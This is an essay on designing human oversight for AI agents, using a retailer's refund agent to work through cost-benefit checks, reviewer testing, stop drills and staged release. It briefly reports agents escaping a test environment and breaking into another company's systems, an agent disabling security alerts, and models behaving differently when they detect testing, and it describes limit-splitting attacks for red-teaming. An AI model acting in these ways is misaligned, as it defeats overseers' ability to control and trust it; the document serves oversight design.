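The management scholar Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, based the choice of control on whether an organisation understands how human work produces its result and whether it can measure that result.

| | Can measure the result | Cannot measure the result |
|---|---|---|
| Understands the process | Control behaviour or output (the Apollo moon programme) | Control behaviour (a tin-can plant) |
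| Does not understand the process | Control output (a fashion boutique) | Rely on shared values (a research laboratory) |

At the tin-can plant, a manager who sees every worker and machine follow the right steps knows that the cans are being made properly. Nobody can write rules for being a good boutique buyer, but the owner can measure each buyer's sales, margins and markdowns. The Apollo engineers could specify every step and would also know whether the capsule came back. They monitored every step because a single failure would have been unacceptable. The research laboratory has no rules for making a discovery, and a discovery's value may take decades to appear, so the company selects scientists whose long training has taught them what good work is.

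An AI agent is usually most like the boutique's buyer. The retailer has to check the settlements because it can't tell from a language model's internal calculations whether the model will judge a claim well. The Apollo case shows why an irreversible bank transfer needs approval beforehand, even though anyone can see afterwards where the money went.

An organisation can also change which case it is in by finding an outside reference to check results against. The warehouse log, for example, lets the retailer measure the result without understanding the model. It is worth looking for one that is easy to obtain before choosing a form of authority.

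Ouchi saw how much work a good measure can save at a parts distributor. Its purchasing department bought about 100,000 items from some 3,000 manufacturers with only 22 employees, while its warehouses employed about 1,400. He credited competitive bidding, which let buyers compare prices instead of studying how each supplier worked. The figures illustrate the idea but are weak evidence for it, because moving boxes takes more people than placing orders, and managers made up a slightly larger share of the staff in purchasing than in the warehouses.

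In Ouchi's account, one drawback of close monitoring is that it offends employees, who become less committed and then need even closer supervision. This problem largely disappears with software. An organisation can log every action an agent takes, although it still has to pay someone to read the logs.

### Can training stand in for shared values?

Ouchi called control by shared values "clan" control. It depends on careful selection and long socialisation, as when a hospital relies on doctors and nurses whose training covered integrity as well as skill. He warned that evaluation in a clan is slow and subtle, so a group whose members lack commitment can go badly wrong before anyone corrects it. Clan control also works poorly when staff turnover is high.

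AI laboratories attempt something similar when they train models on written principles. Anthropic's training on ethical advice changed how a model behaved in scenarios quite unlike the training examples, which gives the comparison some experimental support. A deployer whose outputs are hard to measure therefore gets some protection from its vendor's training.

*The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (Liu, 2026) argues that the comparison with human organisations fails here. In Liu's account, a group of agents behaves consistently because of its prompts, memory, tools and permissions, without the identity, trust or moral responsibility that sustain human groups. An agent assigned to review another's work does so because its instructions and permissions call for it, whereas a human reviewer may also care about professional standards. Liu doesn't measure how training affects values, and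 Anthropic's results suggest that training matters more than this account allows.

Liu's argument is stronger on what keeps values stable. A doctor who cuts corners may feel guilty and may lose a licence or the respect of colleagues, whereas an agent has no licence to lose. A thousand copies of an agent can also share the same fault. Turnover is more abrupt too, because a vendor's update can replace all of an organisation's agents overnight.

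A deployer choosing a form of authority is safest assuming that training lowers the error rate by an amount that still has to be measured. Where nobody can measure the output, as with a long-term research strategy, Ouchi's reasoning supports giving the decision to qualified people who share the organisation's aims, though they can still use an AI system's draft.

### How authority affects effort

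Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) modelled a different problem, which is that people may work less hard when a decision is no longer theirs. According to an account by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, which includes comments from Athey, employees who have the final say have more reason to gather information. A firm may therefore do better by leaving a decision to a person, even when the AI would decide better, because the person will then pay attention.

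The model distinguishes four arrangements. If the AI decides, it may be good enough to replace the person, or unreliable enough to need someone to catch its errors. An unreliable AI works best when it errs often enough to keep people alert. If the person decides, a good AI may add to their effort without weakening their motivation. In the remaining arrangement, which Athey and colleagues call "antagonistic AI", the system favours outcomes the person dislikes, giving them a reason to investigate and argue for something else.

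Stanford HAI illustrates the trade-off with hiring managers who prefer applicants like themselves. An AI trained on their past choices would copy the bias, and the managers could accept its recommendations without much thought. If the firm instead trained an unbiased AI but left the final decision to the managers, they would work harder, reading every application to make a case for the people they favour, and the bias would remain. If the AI could overrule them, there would be less bias, but the managers would have little reason to put in effort.

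This model is theoretical, and its more surprising advice suits some workplaces badly. A retailer shouldn't tolerate wrong refunds to keep its reviewers attentive when it could try seeded errors, which harm no customer. The more useful lesson is that people who review large claims should have real power to decide them.

### Which cases to automate

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested how to divide cases between people and an AI system. The task was to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. OpenAI's GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 80% of the statements rated at 80% were true.

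If the AI gives a statement a probability *x* of being true, following the AI will be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. Agarwal and colleagues compared this with *V*(*x*), the probability that a person who has seen *x* decides correctly. An organisation that wants the most correct answers should automate the cases where the AI's probability of being right is higher than *V*(*x*) and give the rest to people.

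The researchers estimated *V* in July 2024 from 1,501 participants, who each judged 30 statements, could search the web and earned a bonus for correct answers. When the AI was completely unsure, giving a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than if they had followed the AI. In September, the researchers tested five arrangements on 2,000 other participants. Four of them appear below beside full automation.

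| Who decides | Correct | Average human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| The AI, always | 73.3% | None |
| People, without seeing the AI's assessment | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, after seeing the AI's assessment | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people who see its assessment | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people who do not see it | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

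Dividing the cases between the AI and people was more accurate than having people decide every case with the AI's help, and took less than half the time. Once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its assessments of the rest made no significant difference, since an assessment near 50% contains little useful information.

People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was completely unsure, which fits the concern about effort. But those who had to decide every case still did better with the AI's assessment than without it, so the reduced effort didn't justify hiding the assessment. Participants decided every statement they saw, so the experiment does not test what happens when people lose the final say.

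Agarwal and colleagues attribute most of the participants' mistakes in using the AI to overconfidence in their own information. They estimate that correcting this would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting neglect of the AI's information would have added only 0.1. Professional radiologists in an earlier experiment erred differently, by giving the AI too little weight. Even so, Agarwal, Moehring and Rajpurkar reached similar advice from that experiment. They concluded that, unless such mistakes can be corrected, each case should go either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by AI.

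The best division of work between people and AI changes as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from 2026, the best arrangement would still give people a substantial but much smaller share of the statements, and would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. I would not apply that result to refunds, because the reviewer can see a warehouse log that the agent can't read.

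#### Setting the line without a reliable probability

Many deployers have no trustworthy estimate of the probability that an answer is right. They may have one model that drafts answers and another that scores them and sends weak ones back for revision, but the scores may be only weakly related to whether the answers are right. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, use experts' judgments to decide which answers such a system may release without review.

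The organisation first sets the highest error rate it will accept, such as 5%. It then runs the system on pilot tasks with different passing scores, and experts judge the answers that pass. Cho and Sun test whether each combination of passing score and number of attempts has an error rate convincingly below the limit. They then choose the qualifying combination that appears to release the most answers. For a single combination and a 5% limit, 59 correct answers in a row would be enough at 95% confidence. Comparing many combinations takes more evidence, since a bad one is more likely to pass by luck.

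On questions about financial reports, the share of answers released without review rose from 2.5% to about 24% as the experts judged more answers. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong. Simply trusting answers that consistently scored well either exceeded the 5% limit or released at most 1.3% of all answers.

The guarantee holds only while the models and the mix of tasks stay the same, so a vendor's update would mean repeating the work. Cho and Sun also count every error equally. An error on a large claim costs the retailer forty times as much as one on a small claim, so it would need separate limits for each.

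### When a check pays

To compare those errors in money, suppose an output is wrong with probability *p*, and a reviewer catches a wrong output with probability *d*, the detection rate. One check then stops an error with probability *p* × *d*. If each error it stops would have cost *L*, the check saves *p* × *d* × *L* on average. It pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *c* is the cost of the check.

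For a small refund claim, the check saves 0.02 × 0.7 × $50 = $0.70 and costs $1.50. For a large claim, it saves 0.05 × 0.7 × $2,000 = $70 and costs $5. The retailer should therefore check every large claim, but not every small one.

Better reviewers wouldn't make it worthwhile to check every small claim, because even someone who caught every error would save only $1 per check, which is less than the check costs. If showing the warehouse record beside each claim cut that cost below $0.70, it would pay to check them all. It may also pay to check only the riskiest small claims, since each check saves $3.50 where one in ten is wrong.

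Checking large claims would still be worthwhile if reviewers caught far fewer errors. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and a reviewer with that detection rate would save 0.05 × 0.136 × $2,000 = $13.60 per claim. The check would save more than it costs at any detection rate above 5%.

Two assumptions make checks look better than they may be. One is that catching an error prevents the whole loss. If staff check a refund after the money has gone and recover only half of such payments, the check is worth half as much. The other is that reviewers never reject a correct output. If they do so at a rate *f*, and each wrong rejection costs *W*, the condition becomes

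*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *W*.

If reviewers wrongly reject 10% of correct settlements, checking large claims at a detection rate of 70% is still worthwhile unless each wrong rejection costs more than about $680. At a detection rate of 13.6%, that threshold falls to about $90, and an angry customer and a second review could easily cost more than that. A careless reviewer can be worth having on large claims, but may not be if they also raise many false alarms.

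### Applying the rule to refunds

The retailer can keep its $200 limit and let the agent draft large settlements, which staff would check against the warehouse log before approving. Approval would cost $500 a month and prevent about $7,000 in losses.

Alternatively, staff could settle the large claims themselves. With approval, if reviewers catch 70% of errors, the ones they miss cost an expected $30 per claim. Settling by hand is better if the extra staff time and the staff's own mistakes together cost less than that. If reviewers caught only 13.6% of errors, the expected loss would rise to about $86, making the case for settling by hand much stronger.

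The retailer can use the same arithmetic to set the limit. At a 5% error rate, a $5 check is worth its cost when the potential loss is above about $143, so $200 is a reasonable limit. If better instructions cut the error rate to 2%, the break-even loss would rise to about $357, and the retailer could let the agent pay somewhat larger claims alone.

Checking a small claim loses money if the check only corrects that claim, but checking a sample of claims can also show why the agent makes mistakes. Suppose half of the 198 monthly errors on small claims come from one misread rule, such as counting the return period from the wrong date. Those 99 errors cost $4,950 a month.

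A random sample of 500 small claims costs $750 to review. It would contain about ten errors, five of them from the misread rule, and reviewers would catch about seven of the ten. They would have about a 97% chance of catching at least one error from the misread rule and about an 86% chance of catching at least two, which would make a shared cause easier to recognise. If staff find the cause and correct the agent's instructions, the retailer saves $4,950 in each following month.

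The sample also recovers about $350 directly, so its net cost is $400. Even if it had only a one-in-ten chance of leading to a correction that worked, it would pay for itself within a month of the correction.

| Arrangement | Monthly cost of checks | Expected losses left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | $0 | $19,900 | $19,900 |
| Check every claim | $15,350 | $5,970 | $21,320 |
| Approve large claims only | $500 | $12,900 | $13,400 |
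| Approve large claims and sample 500 small ones | $1,250 | $12,550 | $13,800 |
| The same, after correcting the misread rule | $1,250 | $7,775 | $9,025 |

Checking every claim costs more than checking none. The best arrangement requires approval for large claims and samples small ones, mainly to supply feedback. It depends on someone examining the errors to find their cause. If the team only corrected the seven claims it caught, the cost would stay at $13,800 a month.

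Error rates change, so the retailer should repeat the calculation. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) models authority as a weight an organisation divides between an AI's recommendation and that of an established process. The weight shifts as evidence about the AI's reliability changes, and the AI's own stated confidence does not count as proof. In simulations, this approach did better than five simpler policies when the AI was fragile, improving or good, but a policy that immediately cut the AI's influence did better when the AI was persistently poor. A refund is either paid or refused, so the retailer can't blend two answers, but it can move the $200 line up or down as its samples come in.

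### What the rule leaves out

A customer or job applicant may have a legal or moral right to have a person consider their case, whether or not this saves the organisation money. The organisation should decide which actions need human involvement because of such a right before it compares costs.

The rule also works badly for rare disasters. Suppose the refund agent could send the entire customer file to a stranger, at a cost of $5 million. Even 3,000 clean cases would show only that the probability is below about 0.1% per action, so a check that catches 70% of these errors could be worth anything from almost nothing to $3,500. Averaging also gives the same value to a certain loss of $50 and a one-in-100,000 chance of losing $5 million, although the second could bankrupt the retailer. For such actions, the retailer should remove the agent's access to the file, which protects the business without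 an estimate of the probability.

Another gap is that the loss may fall on someone other than the retailer. If the agent wrongly refuses a $50 refund, the customer is $50 worse off and the retailer, at least at first, is $50 better off. A retailer that counted only its own losses would conclude that checking refusals is never worth the money. It should include the customer's loss in *L*, and its samples should cover refusals as well as payments. It should also count harm to people who are neither customers nor staff, such as someone whose account a thief uses to collect a refund, because they have no say in how much the retailer spends on checks.

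### How organisations choose in practice

The 18 senior software practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* in March and April 2026 described choices that depended more on their industry and its regulators than on a calculation of this kind. Nearly all agreed that keeping a person in the loop was the current default, and many expected to move towards monitoring as confidence grew.

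Their organisations established trust in four ways, which the study treats as alternatives suited to different work. Some relied on containment. A team running a government's digital services, for example, controlled its language model by never giving it access to citizens' raw personal data. An airline crew-planning company relied on measuring outcomes and learning from them. Its development lead found AI most valuable for handling disruptions, where results come back within seconds, and least valuable for monthly planning, where they take weeks. Feedback is probably a poor main safeguard when an organisation takes weeks to learn of its mistakes.

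A defence company took a statistical approach and accepted answers that varied within an agreed margin, but its customers struggled to say what margin they would accept. Engineers of underwater vehicles used staged tests and gave a vehicle more autonomy only after it had passed a test of each new ability. One team extended the autonomy of a $5 million vehicle without repeating the tests. The vehicle went off course during a trial in a controlled environment, and its emergency stop ended the run.

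A retail bank came closest to a single rule by requiring a person in the loop for every AI system. Its engineering lead acknowledged that this limited the benefits and described it as a deliberate trade for lower risk. A blanket rule is easy to explain to a regulator and leaves busy teams little room to argue for exceptions. But the bank has to pay for human review even where an error would do almost no harm, and those routine reviews can tire the people who also have to catch serious mistakes.

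The study's main hypothesis is that organisations have problems when an agent's authority doesn't match the checks around it. Too much authority creates risk, and too many checks create needless friction. This is close to a qualitative version of the *p* × *d* × *L* rule. The interviews are consistent with the hypothesis but can't test it, because the researchers chose participants for variety and did not measure how well each arrangement worked. Participants also said that the work of validating AI output was growing faster than people's capacity to do it, as one would expect given the effort individual approvals take.

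McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) estimates that oversight accounts for 70–75% of the variable running costs of a banking customer-service agent, and tokens for 20–25%. On those figures, halving the amount of oversight would cut variable costs by more than a third, while halving the price of tokens would cut them by only about a tenth. This is one consultancy's estimate for one type of agent, and it excludes fixed costs such as infrastructure and maintenance. McKinsey says that tokens cost much more for work such as writing code.

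Even at that price, McKinsey expects risk specialists and other experts to review only 10–20% of an agent's runs for opening bank accounts. It advises companies to redesign the work so that fewer cases need an expert and each review is simpler.

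## Assigning the authority and testing it before launch

In the cheapest arrangement the retailer has found, the refund agent pays small claims itself, staff approve the 100 large ones, and reviewers check a random 500 of the small ones. If staff cost $30 an hour, the check costs assumed so far allow three minutes for a small claim and ten for a large one, so the 600 checks take about 42 hours a month. The retailer should schedule those hours before launch, because reviewers who fit the checks around a full job will probably skim.

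### Who does what

The retailer needs an owner, reviewers, people who can stop the agent and someone who can change it. The owner decides which claims the agent may handle and answers for the result. IMDA describes how the professional services firm PwC divides this work in Singapore for a group of agents that draft internal reports. The use case owner confirms that the use is appropriate and remains accountable for it, including the human oversight. A technology risk team advises on access and controls, the developers manage updates, and specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it.

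Naming an owner also makes it harder to blame the last reviewer to handle a claim. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that whoever sets an agent's rules in advance must answer for what it does, even without being at fault, because that person had the chance to take precautions. A reviewer with three minutes per claim has much less opportunity to do so.

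Reviewers need the skill, time and information to disagree with the agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends including known wrong outputs in reviewers' training. X0PA, a recruitment software company in one of IMDA's case studies, teaches recruiters where its agents tend to go wrong, for example with unusual career paths. The retailer could do the same with split deliveries and gifts.

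Reviewers must also be able to override or stop the agent without being penalised. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, the consultant Dan Leiva warns that nobody will push the "red button" if doing so carries a penalty. An ordinary productivity target can penalise reviewers in this way. Suppose rejecting a claim takes 15 minutes longer than approving it, because the reviewer has to write to the customer. A reviewer who rejects four claims a month falls an hour behind a colleague who approves everything. The retailer should adjust its targets to allow for the extra time, or drop them for review work.

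The person who can change the agent collects the reviewers' corrections, rewrites the agent's instructions and tells the vendor about faults the retailer can't fix. One person should do this so that the instructions stay consistent.

### The oversight template, filled in

Gaube and colleagues offer a template for writing these jobs down. The first part covers the task, the AI system, the people who use it and the organisation around them. For the refund agent, it would record that the agent pays or refuses claims, can pay up to $200 on its own and cannot read the warehouse log. The second part sets out who monitors the system in each layer of oversight, how they judge risks, and when and how they intervene.

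| | Real-time layer | Systemic layer | Compliance layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Stop a wrong large refund before payment | Find and correct causes of repeated errors | Keep refunds within the law and the retailer's policy |
| Who | Reviewers on shift | The person who edits the agent's instructions | A compliance officer outside the refund team |
| What they monitor | The agent's draft beside the warehouse record | The monthly sample of 500 small claims, and complaints | Refusals, a sample of approvals, overdue corrections |
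| When they intervene | The record doesn't support the draft | Two errors share a cause, or the sample contains 14 errors | A refusal breaks the policy, or customer data leaks |
| What they can do | Reject the draft or stop the agent | Change the instructions, lower the $200 limit or pause the agent | Order a correction or a pause |

Gaube and colleagues filled in the template for an AI system that scores recorded job interviews. Poor audio causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and these errors can lower scores. A hiring manager checks individual recordings, a technician looks for shifts between groups of applicants, and compliance officers judge whether reported problems concern fairness. By writing down the roles, they found a risk that neither of two official overseers would act because responsibility was divided between them.

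The completed form still has gaps. It sets no thresholds for intervening, so everyone uses their own discretion. The hiring manager is also responsible for finishing the task quickly, which is a reason to check less carefully. Gaube and colleagues tried the template on four example cases but did not measure whether organisations that use it catch more errors.

### Rule, mechanism and evidence

A completed template is only a plan. An article on the legal website Mondaq distinguishes between the control stated in a policy, the mechanism that carries it out and the evidence that it operated.

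| Rule on paper | Mechanism | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Staff approve refunds above $200 | The payment account refuses larger transfers without a reviewer's code | Failed attempts to get round the limit, and records of what reviewers saw |
| Any reviewer can stop the agent | A button cuts the bank connection without a manager's consent | Times from a drill |
| Staff correct repeated errors | A named person goes through reported errors every week | The agent's decisions before and after a correction |

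A retailer's policy can require approval for payments that its software makes without it. Even a retailer that has a mechanism to enforce the rule may not know whether it works. An approval log alone is weak evidence, because it may show only that someone clicked "approve", not that they reviewed the payment.

The best evidence that a limit works comes from trying to break it. IMDA describes how the consultancy Knovel tested an internal agent at City Developments, a Singapore property company. Testers logged in with accounts restricted to certain business areas and asked indirect questions about the others, such as a hotel's quarterly revenue. The retailer's staff could try to get the agent to issue a $201 refund, or to settle a $1,950 claim as ten payments of $195. The second attempt might well succeed, since each payment is below the limit.

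### Running the agent beside staff

In a trial run, the agent decides real claims but cannot pay them, while staff settle the same claims as usual without seeing its decisions. Someone then compares the two sets of decisions.

Suppose that, out of 9,900 small claims, the agent gets 198 wrong and staff get 99 wrong, including 20 that the agent also got wrong. If the only choices are to pay or refuse, the agent and staff will disagree on 257 claims. Looking up those claims in the warehouse log costs about $386, compared with $14,850 for looking up every claim. It reveals 178 of the agent's errors and 79 of the staff's, so the retailer can compare the agent with the people who do the job now. The 20 shared errors are among the claims on which the agent and staff agree, so the retailer should also check a random sample of those claims.

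The trial should also record the agent's steps. In a test by Google and the Singapore government, which IMDA describes, an agent filling in applications for social assistance often included personal details that the application didn't need. Its written reasoning showed that it sometimes assumed it had to use everything it had received. The retailer would miss a fault like this if it compared only decisions to pay or refuse.

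Replaying old cases is a cheaper first step. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes giving new models real past conversations to continue, while another model simulates their tools' responses. If the simulation is inconsistent, the model being tested may detect that the situation is artificial and behave differently.

OpenAI also replayed its July security incident with its new monitoring in place. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before they broke into another company's systems. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew about the incident when it expanded the monitoring, so the replay is weaker evidence of how the monitoring would perform in the next one.

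### Seeding errors

The trial run measures only how often the agent is wrong. Seeded errors can measure how often reviewers would notice. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a procedure for testing the judgment of AI systems that would also suit human reviewers. The tester establishes the right answer independently, keeps a verified copy, introduces one known error, and records what information was available and how long the review took. Because each case contains only one error, the tester can tell what a reviewer missed.

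Some seeded errors should look normal. *Looks Fine to Me* reports a controlled experiment in which 36 people worked on programming tasks with an agent that sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a silent defect. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. They ran generic checks that couldn't expose the defects, or saw evidence of them and misread it.

Suppose the retailer's reviewers catch 45 of 50 seeded errors, a detection rate of 90%. With only 50 errors, luck could have moved that figure noticeably. A true rate *d* is compatible with the result, at the usual 95% level, if

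|0.9 − *d*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*d*(1 − *d*)/50).

The right-hand side is roughly the furthest that luck would normally move the result from the true rate. If the true rate were 70%, this would be about 13 percentage points, so a result of 90% would be very unlikely. Solving for *d* gives an interval of about 79% to 96%. Reviewers would have to catch at least 42 of 50 seeded errors to show that the true rate is higher than the 70% assumed so far.

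An average detection rate can hide a weak reviewer. If five reviewers each received ten of the errors, four could have caught all of theirs and the fifth only half. The average can also hide a kind of error that people often miss. Reviewers might have caught all of 40 obvious errors but only five of ten subtle ones. If half of the agent's real errors are subtle, the detection rate in practice would be closer to 75%.

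When reviewers miss an error, the retailer needs to find out why. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between having the right information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly. A reviewer who never saw the warehouse record needs a better screen, while one who saw it but misunderstood the return date needs training. The retailer should also count how many correct drafts reviewers reject.

#### When reviewers know about the test

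People often have good reasons to work harder during a test. In ordinary work, a missed error mostly harms the employer, but in a test it may also damage the reviewer's reputation. Reviewers who know about the test expect errors and look for them. They are right to, because adding 50 errors to a month's 600 checks would raise the total from about 15 to 65. Managers may give them more time than usual.

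A retailer that measures its reviewers only in announced tests will probably overestimate how well they perform. Reviewers can still do badly when they know about a test, as Anthropic's testers did when they approved most of the dangerous commands.

*Known Good, Known Bad* compares neutral conditions with an announced audit, and the retailer can do the same. The retailer should tell reviewers that it will seed errors during the year, but announce only some of the dates. If reviewers catch 45 of 50 seeded errors in an announced week and 34 of 50 in unannounced weeks, the retailer should plan on the lower rate, 68%, which has an interval of about 54% to 79%. If it continues these tests after launch, its software must remove the seeded claims before payment.

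The retailer should measure this difference even if the direction seems obvious. OpenAI studied models that tend to adjust to what they think a test is looking for. To its researchers' surprise, these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. People may not behave like these models, but the retailer's expectation could also be wrong.

### A timed stop drill

In a stop drill, someone outside the refund team simulates a fault, such as a test account that keeps receiving the same refund. They record when staff notice the fault, when someone decides to stop the agent and when payments stop. A fast shutdown, like OpenAI's 35-second halt, shortens only the time between the decision and the end of payments.

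Suppose staff take 40 minutes to notice the fault, 90 minutes to decide whether to stop the agent and one minute to stop it. At about 14 claims an hour, the agent would settle about 30 claims in that time, 21 of them while people were deciding. The retailer could avoid most of those 21 by letting the reviewer on shift stop the agent without asking anyone.

The retailer should hold at least one drill at night or while the owner is away. IMDA recommends that systems deny an agent's actions by default when its human supervisors are unreachable. The drill can test whether the software does this, and should also test whether alerts still reach people. OpenAI reports that one of its agents disabled security alerts because it thought an instruction not to send Slack messages applied to those alerts. Staff should then practise finding the wrong payments and restarting the agent, since people may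 hesitate to stop an agent they don't know how to restart.

### Following one correction to the end

Suppose a reviewer reports that the agent has misread the return period. The retailer tracks the report until the agent's behaviour changes, recording who acts on it and when. Before changing the instructions, staff set aside 20 claims whose outcome depends on whether the period is counted from the order date or from delivery. If the agent gets two of them right before the change and 19 afterwards, and its other decisions haven't got worse, the correction has worked.

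If the behaviour doesn't change, someone has to find out where the correction failed. Baum and colleagues divide such failures into failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection. In the refund case, the retailer might have chosen the wrong rule, or turned the right rule into an ambiguous instruction. The agent might fail to follow a clear instruction, or nobody might check whether it complies. A policy manager would have to fix the wrong rule, but the person who edits the instructions could fix the wording.

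### Releasing in stages

Testing can't cover everything an agent might do. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list every sequence of actions and every failure in advance, and that testing agents over many steps costs much more than testing single answers. Releasing an agent in stages limits the damage from faults the tests missed.

In November 2026, OpenAI described the stages its models go through before release. During research, models work in isolated environments, and the company has its strongest models try to break out. Employees then use a model for practical work before it becomes available outside the company. OpenAI evaluates the model and its safeguards at each stage, and the model needs a safety review before it moves to the next one.

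Use by staff carries its own risks. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains that employees can give a model access to the wider internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI therefore relies more at this stage on the model's alignment, system-level safeguards and live monitoring.

The reviews can delay a release, and OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But the company is reviewing its own products. It says its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, so it is unclear when either must be involved.

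Raj reports that OpenAI now requires an approved safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, for every research job that runs agents. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, called full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard. Approval may therefore mean less at OpenAI than in those industries.

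Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) has also released coding agents in stages, according to IMDA. In October 2025, after testing for common failures and attacks, it gave its employees two agents, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode. Employees could use the agents only on lower-risk systems and could not connect them to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking agents to other software. Meanwhile, GovTech set up central logging, tried out a way to connect approved tools, and attacked its safeguards to test them.

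By mid-2026, GovTech was starting to extend the agents to developers in other agencies, with vendors and contractors to follow. After the first phase, it also let users run agents in isolated environments where some commands don't need constant approval, to reduce the burden on people approving actions.

The retailer could start with a tenth of its small claims, about 33 a day. A fault that went unnoticed for three days would then affect about a hundred claims instead of a thousand.

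### Deciding to launch

The self-driving car company Waymo sets performance criteria before it launches new software or extends the conditions in which its cars drive, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). An organisation that deploys an agent should likewise fix its pass marks before it sees any results. The retailer might choose these:

| Test | Pass mark | If it fails |
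|---|---|---|
| Attempts to break the $200 limit | None succeeds, including split payments | No launch |
| Trial run | The agent gets at most 3% of small claims wrong | Correct the agent and repeat the trial |
| Seeded errors in ordinary weeks | Reviewers catch at least 42 of 50 | Staff settle large claims by hand |
| Stop drill | Payments cease within 45 minutes of the fault | No launch |
| One correction | The agent's decisions change within five working days | Launch with a tenth of small claims at most |

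Reviewers who caught 45 errors in an announced week and 34 in ordinary weeks would fail. The retailer could still launch the agent for small claims while staff settled the large ones.

The owner probably wants to launch, so someone else needs the power to refuse. At the retailer, that person could be the finance controller, if their bonus doesn't depend on the launch. Under Waymo's process, the most important safety issues go to senior managers, who are accountable for acting on them. Reviewers should also be able to record an objection, because they know whether the tests resembled their ordinary work.

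After launch, the retailer should be quicker to reduce the agent's authority than to extend it. Any reviewer can stop the agent at once, and the retailer should pause it after 14 reported errors in the monthly sample of 500, or ten in a sample of 300. Raising the $200 limit should take longer and might require three months of good samples, a new seeded-error test and the controller's consent.

Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer at the technology services company Cognizant, told TechTarget that the company wants to delegate more to its agents as its trust in them grows. That is reasonable if the trust comes from measured results, but people can also trust an agent whose errors they have missed.

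The organisation should repeat the relevant tests whenever it gives the agent a new model, refund policy or tool. OpenAI warns that evidence which justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

The retailer also needs records that show at what stage errors are found. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies track whether a person reviewed each output, how much AI helped with the review, what defects the output had and when someone discovered them. If the retailer's reviewers find 30 errors in the claims they check, and another 20 emerge in the same claims after payment, the reviewers caught at most 60% of the errors, since others may never have been found.

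### Warning signs

IMDA lists low override rates and short response times as possible signs of rubber-stamping. Whether an override rate is too low depends on how often the agent is wrong. If 5% of the 100 large claims are wrong and reviewers catch 70% of those errors, they should reject three or four claims a month. About 3% of months would have no rejections by chance, and the chance of two such months in a row is less than one in a thousand. But if the agent's error rate had fallen to 1%, about half of all months would have no rejections. Seeded errors can show whether the agent has improved or the reviewers have stopped checking.

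IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. The retailer should investigate before correcting such a reviewer, who may be the only one opening the warehouse record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing a sample of cases where reviewers agreed with the AI and requiring a written reason for agreeing as well as disagreeing, which would make reviewers less likely to approve just to save effort.

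A queue that outgrows the staff is easier to see. If 600 claims a month need checking and reviewers have time for 550, the backlog will reach 300 after six months, more than two weeks' work. Reviewers may then skim to catch up, and a manager might mistake the faster reviews for progress. The owner should add reviewers or sample fewer small claims, though a smaller sample will reveal less.

Failing to apply corrections can cost more than either. In the retailer's case, each month that the misread return rule goes uncorrected costs another $4,950, and reviewers who keep seeing the same error may stop reporting it. The owner should track how long each correction has been waiting and set a deadline after which staff take over the affected claims.
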